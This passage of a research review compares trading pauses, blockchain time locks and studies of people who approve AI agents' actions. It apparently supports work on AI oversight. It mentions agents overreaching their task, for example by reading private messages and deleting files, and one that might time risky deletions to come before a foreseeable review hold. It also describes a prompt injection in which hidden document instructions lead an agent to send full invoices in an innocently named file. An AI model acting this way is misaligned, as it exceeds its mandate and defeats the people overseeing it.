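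Volatility after a pause was about twice as high as after the matched moves, and it stayed high for about 30 minutes. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, which made trading more expensive. But the pauses helped traders find a new price. Orders placed during a pause predicted prices after it well, and they settled around the new level soon after the pause began. Hautsch and Horvath conclude that pauses break price trends but do not calm the market.

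The comparison is imperfect because until 2013 the rule required a price move of 10% in five minutes, while the matched occasions needed only 5%, so some of the paused stocks may have had bigger shocks. Trading also changed between the two periods, although tests found no significant difference in average volatility, volume or the gap between buying and selling prices.

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion for Tokyo. The Tokyo Stock Exchange pauses trading in a stock after its price moves by a set number of yen, which depends on the stock's price. If the limit were 30 yen for every stock between 1,000 and 1,500 yen, a stock at 1,000 yen would pause after a 3% move and one at 1,500 yen after a 2% move. The same news can therefore pause one stock and not the other for a reason that has little to do with either company. Kasahara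 and Yamada use this difference to estimate the effect of the pause itself, with data on 500 large companies a year from 2014 to 2021.

One study finds that a pause reduces volatility over the next half hour by about 31%. A simple comparison of paused and unpaused stocks in the same data gives the opposite result, with higher volatility after pauses.

Kasahara and Yamada can also see each order that arrives during a pause. Most of the orders that matter are new offers to trade against the price move, at prices that help push it back. By the time trading resumes, about 14% of the original move has reversed on average. On 13 March 2020, after the pandemic had sent markets plunging, nearly all the stocks in the sample paused at the open. Orders for Toyota at 9:00 implied a price of 5,850 yen. The exchange widened the permitted range three times while buyers arrived, and Toyota opened at 9:09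 at 5,926 yen.

Both studies may be right, because they measure different things. Hautsch and Horvath compare a market that has a pause rule with one that doesn't, so their results include whatever traders do because they expect a pause. In Tokyo the rule applies to all the stocks, so comparing them doesn't capture that effect. Most Tokyo pauses also happen at the morning open, before trading is under way, whereas Nasdaq pauses interrupt active trading. And a Tokyo pause can end as soon as enough opposing orders arrive, while a Nasdaq pause always lasts five minutes. It would be useful to know how much that last difference matters, because a hold on an AI agent could also end either when a condition is met or after a fixed time.

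The Tokyo results support the idea that a pause helps only if information or buyers arrive during it, much as the option-value models imply. Pauses work best for stocks that trade less often, where a few extra orders make the most difference. They work less well for volatile stocks that have recently fallen, especially when the whole market is falling and few people want to buy. Similarly, a hold on AI agents' actions is probably least useful when many agents go wrong at once and all the reviewers are busy.

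### The rush before a halt

Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts. For example, an investor who would normally sell after a 9% fall may sell at 6% if she knows that trading stops at 7% and that she would then be unable to sell. When enough people do the same, their sales push the market to the 7% threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a market-wide halt. With the halt, prices swing more and trading surges as the market nears the threshold that triggers it, which makes a halt more likely. The paper's data on real markets support these predictions. In the model, a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall.

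Hautsch and Horvath find some of the same effect in single stocks. Volatility was already higher than in the matched cases during the 30 minutes before a pause. But some traders also became more willing to trade against the price move before the pause, apparently because they knew the pause would protect them if the move went too far. A foreseeable pause can therefore encourage helpful trading as well as a rush to leave the market.

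China's trading halts failed within their first week. From January 2016, a new rule halted trading for 15 minutes if an index of large Chinese companies moved 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the rule's first trading day, the index fell 5% and trading halted. Within minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7% and the market closed. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the market closed for the day less than half an hour after it opened. The regulator suspended the rule from 8 January.

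Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, find that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the move to a new price and contributed to volatility. The narrow gap between the thresholds probably made this worse. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would lock investors in until the next day, whereas the American thresholds leave six points between the first halt and the second. But investors also had other reasons to sell that week, including weak economic news and a falling currency, so the rule was not necessarily the main cause of the selling.

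*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines stocks that hit their daily price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull towards the ceiling was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of the threshold for a market-wide halt. The sample was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The US market-wide halt triggered on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, for the first time since October 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. The S&P 500 closed 7.6%, 9.5% and 12% down on the first three days, so prices kept falling after the halts, but it never reached the 13% threshold. On 18 March it recovered to close 5.2% down. This was much more orderly than in China, although it doesn't show that the halts helped. The pandemic was a real reason for shares to be worth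 less, and a 15-minute pause could not change that. Chen, quoted by MIT Sloan, questioned whether the market needed to be paused so often during "a major fundamental shock".

An AI agent doesn't fear being stuck with falling shares, as a trader might, but it may have a deadline. If it can tell when a hold will begin, such as after its hundredth deletion or when a reviewer comes on duty at nine, it could finish the riskiest work first because that is the quickest plan. Market data can't show whether agents do this, but a developer could test it by giving agents the same task with and without advance notice of a hold and comparing the order of their actions.

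### Cancelling trades

Exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades, a remedy that many other overseers lack. After the flash crash, they cancelled trades at prices that differed by 60% or more from the price at 2:40 p.m. About 70% of the securities affected were exchange-traded funds, baskets of investments that trade like a single share.

Cancelling trades is a limited remedy even here. An investor who sold at 59% below the earlier price got nothing back, and Knight still lost more than $460 million. Cancelling a trade can also hurt the other party. If someone buys a share at a tenth of its value and resells it an hour later, cancelling the purchase means they have sold a share they no longer own. CFTC and SEC staff wanted more consistent and predictable cancellation rules for this kind of reason.

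An exchange can cancel a trade because it has a record of both parties' sides and authority over them. A company can restore a file its agent deleted if there is a backup, and a bank can sometimes recall a payment, but nobody can make a stranger forget a confidential email. A five-second pause before sending the email may therefore be more useful than a five-minute pause before deleting the file.

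## Time locks on self-executing contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, using software that rejects changes to past entries, and normally nobody has the authority to cancel a mistaken trade on it. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that holds assets and moves them automatically. For example, a lending contract takes deposits, makes loans and pays interest without an employee approving each payment. If the program contains a mistake, it makes wrong payments as quickly as it would make correct ones.

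People still need a way to change these programs. Often a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, decides on changes, and its members vote with tokens that anyone can buy. A stranger with enough money could therefore vote through a change that sends everyone's deposits to himself. A time lock gives other people a chance to react before an approved change takes effect.

### From proposal to execution

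Compound, a lending service, had a fairly typical process in 2021. The security company OpenZeppelin describes its timetable:

1. A token holder submits a proposal, including the code that will run if it passes. Voting starts two days later, so that holders can discuss it first.
2. Voting lasts three days.
3. A proposal that passes enters a queue, the time lock, and waits there for two days.
4. The change takes effect.

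*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 DAOs with large treasuries. Half of them vote on the blockchain, and in those DAOs anyone can trigger the final steps once a proposal has passed, so a change goes ahead unless somebody stops it. Nine of these 24 have no time lock. The other 15 have time locks of one to three days.

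Users who dislike a change can withdraw their money during the wait. They don't need voting power or anyone else's agreement, but they have to notice the change in time. Withdrawing doesn't protect the money in the DAO's own treasury.

In 38 of the 48 DAOs, someone can cancel a proposal after it is submitted. Sometimes this is the proposer, who is unlikely to cancel it if it is an attack. In other DAOs it is a small group of keyholders, a minimum number of whom must sign. The 24 DAOs that vote outside the blockchain mostly rely on such a group to carry out the result, so the group can block a change by doing nothing. Pahari and colleagues count 15 DAOs in which no trusted party could block a malicious proposal.

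*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a time lock alone does not stop an unsafe change. Its data also suggest that few people may have checked a proposal before it reaches the queue. Among 52 DAOs, the largest delegate, who votes on behalf of other token holders, controlled a median of 42% of the delegated votes. That delegate alone could meet the minimum turnout in nearly two-thirds of the 38 DAOs where this could be calculated. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (2023) reports that Compound's proposals needed fewer than three voters on average to reach the minimum turnout.

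### The DAO, 2016

The best-known successful delay was an accident. On 17 June 2016 an attacker began draining The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. The same day, Buterin (2016) told users in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the attacker could not withdraw the money for about 27 days. The money had gone into a new fund split off from The DAO, and no money could leave a new fund until its "creation window" ended. The window seems to have been part of setting up a fund, and nobody had intended it as a defence against theft.

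No one had the authority to return the money (Fortune, 2016). Only the people who ran Ethereum itself, including the miners, whose computers add new transactions to the ledger, could stop the attacker. They first considered a temporary freeze. On 24 June, Szilágyi announced software that let miners vote on the freeze about six days later, and described it as a way to give people more time (*DAO Wars*, 2016).

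Four days after that, developers found that the freeze could slow down the whole network. Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, suggested voting against it and pointed out that nobody could withdraw the money before 14 July. The short wait before the freeze took effect had given developers time to find the mistake in this rushed repair, and the longer wait on withdrawals meant they could drop the freeze without immediately losing the money.

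That left the option of changing the ledger to move the money back. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* describes three positions. Buterin had suggested the freeze, which would have left the ledger's history intact. Stephan Tual of the company Slock.it wanted to recover everything. In an open letter, the attacker argued that he had only used the code as written, so blocking him would itself be theft.

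Other opponents had a better argument than the attacker's letter. Ethereum had promised that no authority could override its contracts. If a majority could take ether, Ethereum's currency, from a thief, a later majority could take it from someone who was merely unpopular. Supporters could reply that ether would also be worth little if its users let a thief keep a large share of it. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that "no decision is the right one", and announced that a vote of ether holders would set the default in one of the main Ethereum programs. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reports 87% in favour at the last update.

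The change took effect on 20 July, six days after the date Lange had given, with the money still in place. Buterin (2016) reports in *Hard Fork Completed* that the change moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim their share, and that roughly 85% of miners followed it. Some of those who objected kept the old ledger running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. The foundation put its resources into the changed ledger but said in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) that it had never opposed such alternatives.

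The four-week delay mattered. If the attacker could have sold the ether on the first day, changing the ledger would have taken it from innocent buyers, and far fewer people might have supported the change. But the delay worked only because a large community noticed the theft immediately and could eventually agree to override its own system.

### Beanstalk, 2022

Beanstalk, which issued a currency meant to hold a stable value, had a process for urgent changes. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reports that this process required a 24-hour wait and about two-thirds of the votes. On 17 April 2022, after a harmful proposal had waited 24 hours, an attacker temporarily obtained about 80% of the votes and carried it out. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers' account, puts the theft at about $77 million of users' assets.

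The Beanstalk proposal was public for about a day, and nobody stopped it. It was Easter weekend, which can't have helped, but the order of events was a bigger problem. Compound's time lock comes after the vote, so everybody watching knows the change is about to happen. Beanstalk's wait came before the decisive votes, so the proposal would have seemed unlikely to pass to anyone watching. By the time it had a majority, there was no delay left in which to withdraw money or object.

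Beanstalk Farms described the weakness as previously unknown, so observers also had little reason to look for it. Afterwards, Beanstalk required a group of people to sign before the code could carry out the result of a vote.

### Compound, 2021

In Compound's case the faulty change was an honest mistake. An update called Proposal 62 took effect on 29 September 2021 and started paying some users far too many reward tokens. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported the fault within hours. But Compound could not repair it quickly, because a repair had to go through the same process as any other change. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* says any fix would take at least seven days.

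Members disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Proposal 63 would have temporarily switched off the rewards, but the newsletter Tally warned that this would also affect other companies whose services relied on Compound. The proposal's sponsors cancelled it on 6 October. Proposal 64 repaired the fault without that side effect. It passed by 1,037,107 votes to none, according to Compound's own digest, but still had to wait until 8 October to take effect, nine days after the faulty update.

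The delay therefore failed twice, because nobody found the error in Proposal 62 during the week it provided, and it then kept the faulty code running. Time locks can also make a repair risky. OpenZeppelin points out that a proposed security fix stays visible for all seven days, so anyone can study it and work out what is wrong with the current program.

Some users returned the excess tokens voluntarily. Madhwal and colleagues note that even an emergency power to pause Compound would not necessarily have recovered the tokens already paid out. A pause would still have limited the loss, as disconnecting Knight Capital's router would have.

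### How often somebody cancels

These three cases are famous because a lot of money was at stake. A proposal whose author spots an error on the second day and withdraws it doesn't make the news, so a list of well-known failures makes time locks look worse than they are. Madhwal and colleagues say that their cases cannot show how common such failures are.

There is some evidence of quieter successes. Pahari and colleagues found nine proposals at Aave, another lending service, that were cancelled after passing. We can't tell from the count how many were dangerous. Some may have been harmless but no longer made sense because the market had moved.

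They also looked at attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring tokens, using incidents from *SoK* (2024), Feichtinger and colleagues' survey of attacks. Five of the ten attempts failed, and in each of those a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Of the five that succeeded, four faced no veto, and the fifth succeeded because the veto holder did not use it.

This is the best available evidence that the power to cancel matters, but it rests on only ten cases. If attackers mostly avoid DAOs with an alert veto holder, the comparison misses the attacks that the veto deterred and understates its usefulness. On the other hand, DAOs that appoint a veto holder may be more careful in general, which would make the veto look more useful than it is.

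Compound had no such veto holder in July 2024, when voters rejected two proposals that Pahari and colleagues classify as malicious and then narrowly passed a third. Its supporters cast 82% of their votes in the last 34 minutes, leaving opponents little time to respond. Compound later gave someone a veto, which is understandable, but a veto also lets a few people reject what a majority really wants.

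### How fast emergency powers work

In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and found 601 technical thefts or failures in which an emergency power could in principle have helped. They verified the details of 52 interventions. Keyholders contained the problem in a median of about 30 minutes and delegated councils in 60 to 90 minutes. Interventions that needed a vote took days to weeks.

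Voting, the slowest method, had the highest success rate, at 88%, compared with 54% for councils and 38% for keyholders. But only five of the 52 interventions used a vote, and most of these recovered money after somebody else had frozen it, so they don't show that a vote can stop a theft in progress. The DAO was a similar case, except that a rule in the code had frozen the money.

Elem and Talmon weigh speed against the cost of giving a few people special powers. Their formula for the expected cost of an arrangement is

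Cost = C + Σ p × (T × R + B)

where C is the standing cost of the emergency power, mainly lost trust, which users bear even if nobody ever uses it. For each type of incident, p is its probability, T is the time needed to contain it, and R is the loss per hour. B is the disruption that the intervention causes to everyone else. The sum covers all types of incident.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is only one type of incident, which costs $1 million an hour, and that B is zero. Keyholders have a standing cost of $5 million, a council $2 million, and a vote nothing. The total expected costs, in millions of dollars, are then:

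| Who can act | Time to contain | Cost if p = 10% | Cost if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 0.5 hours | 5.05 | 5.01 |
| Council | 1.25 hours | 2.13 | 2.01 |
| Vote of token holders | 168 hours | 16.80 | 1.68 |

At a 10% risk the council is by far the best choice, but at 1% having no emergency power and accepting a week's delay is cheaper. The choice therefore depends on this risk, which is very hard to estimate because fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the losses in Elem and Talmon's data.

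The formula also assumes that losses build up steadily until somebody intervenes. That roughly fits Compound, but not a theft that is over in seconds, when even the fastest keyholder responds too late and only a delay before the action can help. C is the least certain number. Elem and Talmon adjust it with software that scores the mood of forum posts, which is a rather weak guide to how much an emergency power reduces trust.

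### When the emergency route is the weak point

A council that can skip the time lock can fix a fault like Compound's within hours, but anyone who takes control of the council can skip it too. Beanstalk's attacker used the emergency route because it was faster. In October 2024 attackers compromised the devices that held keys to another lending service, Radiant Capital, and stole about $50 million. Radiant's council took almost two hours to pause the service across three blockchains, and more than four hours after that to remove the compromised signers. MakerDAO, which runs a stable currency, dropped its emergency shutdown, partly because someone might trigger it maliciously.

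Flaws in a time lock's own code can also make it unreliable. OpenZeppelin's *TimelockController Vulnerability Post-mortem* describes a critical flaw in a time lock it had published for others to use, though the company found no critical case with assets at risk. A majority can also shorten the wait legally, as the House of Commons did in 1949. The design in *An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications* (2026) includes a proposal type for changing the time lock's length.

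Some designers have tried putting an expiry date on emergency powers so that users don't have to trust them forever. Balancer, a trading service, let its team pause a pool of money only for a fixed period after the pool was created. When a flaw came to light in November 2025, the team could pause the newer pools and contain the loss there, but its power to pause some older pools had already expired. An expiry date makes sense if older code is safe, but these older pools were still vulnerable. Balancer's next version has a standing emergency committee.

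Emergency intervention by a whole blockchain has become more common since The DAO, but people still object to it. *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* (White) describes how, in September 2026, someone spent $20,200 on enough tokens to take control of two applications holding $9.5 million. The operators of two blockchains limited the loss to $1.8 million by pausing their chains, but one pause stopped everybody else's transactions for about a day. Two months later, the Security Council of the Arbitrum blockchain recovered $30 million linked to a hack, and *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) raised the old question of who should hold such power.

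The most promising compromise is to let a small group stop things quickly but not change them. Aave did this in November 2023, when it paused the affected markets after someone identified a vulnerability, and left the repair and reopening to its ordinary process. Attackers who seize a power to pause can cause disruption and perhaps demand a ransom, but they can't use it to send themselves the money, whereas Beanstalk's emergency route could move funds. Elem and Talmon find that narrow interventions, such as freezing one account or one feature, contain losses at least as often as pausing a whole service or blockchain, although their sample is small.

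Even a narrow pause can do harm, as the companies that relied on Compound's rewards feared. Tally also suggested a fast track with a shorter wait and a higher approval threshold, which would have suited Proposal 64 because nobody opposed it. But Beanstalk's emergency route had the same basic design, and its high threshold did not protect against someone who could briefly obtain 80% of the votes. At a minimum, a fast track would need to count only votes held for some time.

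A company that delays its AI agents' actions faces the same choice when an agent starts deleting the wrong files. If the command to stop the agent has to wait in the same queue as the agent's actions, the delay prolongs the damage. The stop command should skip the queue, but a command that gives the agent new permissions should wait, even if somebody has labelled it an urgent repair.

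## Experiments with people who approve AI agents' actions

People who approve an AI agent's actions see each one in a prompt, which usually waits until they answer, whereas Beanstalk's users had a day to spot a harmful proposal for themselves. If people still approve a harmful action despite such a prompt, lack of time is probably not the reason.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. Auto mode replaces most of its approval prompts with a classifier, a program that blocks actions that look dangerous. To compare the classifier with people, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the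 tester approved it.

Testers blocked the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers would have added little as a second check, because they blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures while making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and no command could do harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. A developer with a real database at risk might read more carefully. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this could have made them more careful or more eager to finish the task. The comparison covers only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so a buyer would also need to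 know how many harmless commands this one blocks.

These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but they probably can't explain a gap of 75 percentage points. Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of prompts, so the testers' readiness to approve was not unusual.

Testers also got worse as they answered more prompts, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation. However, unless the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, part of the drop may be because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

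A hold is worth much less if reviewers perform as they did in these experiments. The hold model described earlier assumed that the reviewer would eventually find nearly every harmful action. If she finds at most 13.6% of them, however long she has, the most a hold can save falls from $80 to about $11 per action. The best hold then lasts two and a half minutes and is worth about four cents. If she finds at most 5%, no hold is worthwhile.

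### Careful people approve too

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. These developers have to live with the results, so they may be more careful than paid testers. Yet among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Some of these actions, such as reading a file that contains passwords, leave no trace in the code, so even a perfect code review would miss them.

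Developers who knew about security incidents or worrying practices approved agents' actions without close review more often than those who didn't. We can't tell why from the survey, but perhaps people who rely heavily on agents both hear about more incidents and have more prompts to get through. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the 61% is only a rough guide to what developers do.

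Refusing may also take more work than approving, because a user who refuses has to explain what the agent should do instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

### Asking less often

If too many prompts wear people out, one remedy is to send fewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared two ways of reducing prompts against the usual method, in which people approve each action. The participants were 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which included sorting email and a trip to the airport.

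Eleven of the actions were needed to do what the user had asked. The other seven went beyond the request, which Yan calls overreach. For example, the agent proposed buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading the user's private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. In another group, an AI model reviewed the actions first, let eight run and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. People in the last group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

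| Who decides | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| An AI model, then the person | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The person's rules, then the person | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

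The rules did badly mostly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved what the agent asked for. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked both attempts to read it without blocking anything the user needed, but only ten of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask".

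It's harder to explain why this group approved so much more than the others when the agent asked. Some of the strictest people had chosen "never", so they saw fewer prompts, leaving more permissive people to answer the rest. But that can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already taken precautions. Yan did not test this, though participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

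Yan also recruited some people later and put them all in the group with rules, which weakens the random assignment. Among the 94 people recruited before that, the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points.

Overreach is a milder problem than a dangerous command. Thirty of the 34 people who approved every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The experiment therefore measures how well people keep an agent to its task, which is only partly a matter of safety. When an action came up that people with rules had earlier said the agent should never take, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases, which is a better sign of lapses.

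The group with automatic review offers a rough test of whether fewer prompts help. Its members saw ten prompts, seven of them overreach, and spent an average of 12 seconds on each. People who saw everything had 18 prompts, also with seven overreach, and spent an average of eight seconds on each. The group with automatic review still blocked slightly less of the overreach, so neither fewer prompts nor more time on each seems to have made its members stricter.

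This test has two weaknesses. The session lasted about 11 minutes, so even 18 prompts may have been too few to tire anyone, whereas the decline in Anthropic's study was clearest after 50. Besides changing the number of prompts, automatic review removed the easy cases and may have led people to assume that a model had already checked the rest. Nobody has varied the number of prompts while keeping everything else the same.

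### More information

Reviewers cannot recognise some harmful actions from the approval prompt alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a document the agent reads lead it to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so even an attentive reviewer has no reason to refuse unless she knows what went into the file.

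Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them 12 requests to judge, six of which broke the user's instructions. Twenty people used each of four screens. The simplest showed a short description of the action, and the next added its exact details. The other two also showed the user's original instructions and the agent's past actions. One listed those past actions in a chronological log. The other, which the researchers call a ledger, linked the relevant events and showed what the requested action would do, such as send the auditor a file built from full invoices.

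| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Instructions and ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People with the ledger approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as people with the plain prompt, and took about twice as long. They probably took longer because they had more to read, and what they read, rather than the extra time, helped them decide. People with the log had the same facts as people with the ledger and took five seconds longer, but approved more unsafe requests.

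However, the ledger's advantage over the log is uncertain. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. But only 20 people used each screen, each making six decisions, and a person who is careless once tends to be careless again. Two people who approved everything would contribute 12 unsafe approvals, enough to account for the whole difference. After adjusting for such patterns, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They had also not registered their analysis in advance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the ledger did no better than the log, and people using each screen approved seven of 30 unsafe requests.

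Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, far more than most reviewers would see at work. Suppose only one request in 100 is unsafe, the rest are harmless, and people with the ledger refuse each kind at the rate they did in the study. For every 100 requests, they would refuse about 14 harmless ones and 0.76 unsafe ones, so only about one refusal in 20 would be justified. They would probably notice this and start refusing less often, which would let more unsafe requests through.

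A clearer screen can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly by searching the web. Half the answers were wrong. Each person judged some answers using a standard record of the agent's steps and others using a new screen that listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one, and stated the agent's assumptions.

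When participants correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new screen and 271 with the standard one. Accuracy was similar, at 77% and 73%. But when they mistook a wrong answer for a right one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the standard one. The new screen repeated the agent's own mistakes, so it showed a green tick for a requirement that the agent had wrongly treated as met. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of this effect is very uncertain, and they judged finished work rather than approving actions. The ledger could still have the same weakness if the software behind it misses a link between two files. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing this with deliberately wrong summaries.

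### More time

People who catch mistakes often take longer over their work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, although the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

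This doesn't show that an extra five minutes would have helped the people who missed the defect. They could have taken the time but chose not to, because they thought they had finished. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Catching the defect also takes time, since a person who suspects a mistake stays to investigate and then repairs it. The longer times may therefore be partly a result of finding the defect rather than a cause of it.

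Skill also seems to have mattered. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

Only an experiment that makes people wait can separate these possibilities. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports a study of 199 people that included a forced wait. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI system suggested replacements but misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button, or give their own answer first.

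When the suggestion was wrong, people who were immediately shown it picked the wrong ingredient it named 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the other three designs combined. This improvement is only weak evidence about waiting, because two of the three designs involved no forced wait and the researchers found no significant differences among the three. Something all three share, such as a chance to think before seeing the AI system's answer, may explain the result.

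The benefit was also limited. On the same questions, people without any AI suggestion found the right ingredient 49% of the time, while people using the three slower designs did so 27% of the time. Across all questions, the slower designs gave no better results than showing the suggestion immediately. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that such designs also make people rely less on correct suggestions.

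In the meal experiment, people waited before they saw the suggestion, whereas a hold on an agent's action comes after the agent has proposed it. The order probably matters. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that people who saw an AI system's advice at the start decided faster, and relied more on wrong advice, than people who saw it afterwards. An overseer who has already seen the agent's proposal may spend the wait thinking of reasons to accept it.

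*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) comes closer to testing a hold. Participants answered 30 two-choice science questions. For each question, they gave an initial answer, saw a simulated AI system's prediction, and then gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the system out of ten. In one version, whenever a participant's trust was above eight, they had to wait ten seconds between seeing the prediction and giving their final answer. These pauses reduced how often people switched to wrong predictions and made their final answers more accurate.

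The pause gave people no new facts, so this is the best evidence that time alone can help. But the screen also asked them to consider the advice carefully, and that request may have helped as much as the ten seconds did. Each version had about 30 participants. Participants learned after every question whether they had been right, which overseers of AI agents often don't. They also had their own answer to compare with the prediction. The pause appeared only when trust was high, and a pause before every action might lose its effect, as warnings do. In the same research, arguments against the AI system's prediction helped less when people saw them every time than when they saw them only at moments of high trust.

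Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking, which appeared before the prediction when trust was low. It made no clear difference. But the message was meant to persuade distrustful people to accept good advice, so the result isn't evidence against using a pause to make trusting people more careful.

Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer over decisions when the stakes were higher, but also tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three methods of making them think harder failed to reduce the bias from the AI system's recommendations. A person who doesn't know how to check a recommendation may just become more anxious during a pause and then follow the recommendation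 anyway.

### How long attention lasts

A visible failure makes people more careful, but one uneventful task afterwards may be enough to make them relax. In two further tasks in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent's code failed its checks, and a message told participants what was wrong. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it was in the very next task, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how hard each task was, but the second figure comes from only six people.

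The effect of feedback may last longer. Halfway through the study, participants saw the results for their first three tasks, including any defects they had missed. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of the increase, because everyone had also done three more tasks by then. A company could give its reviewers similar feedback by inserting fake dangerous commands among the real prompts and telling them which ones they missed. None of these experiments tried this with approval prompts.

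*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating overseers to protect their attention and adding friction at chosen points. The decline that Anthropic measured somewhat supports rotation. But even fresh testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands, so rotation could at best keep overseers near that rate.

### What nobody has isolated

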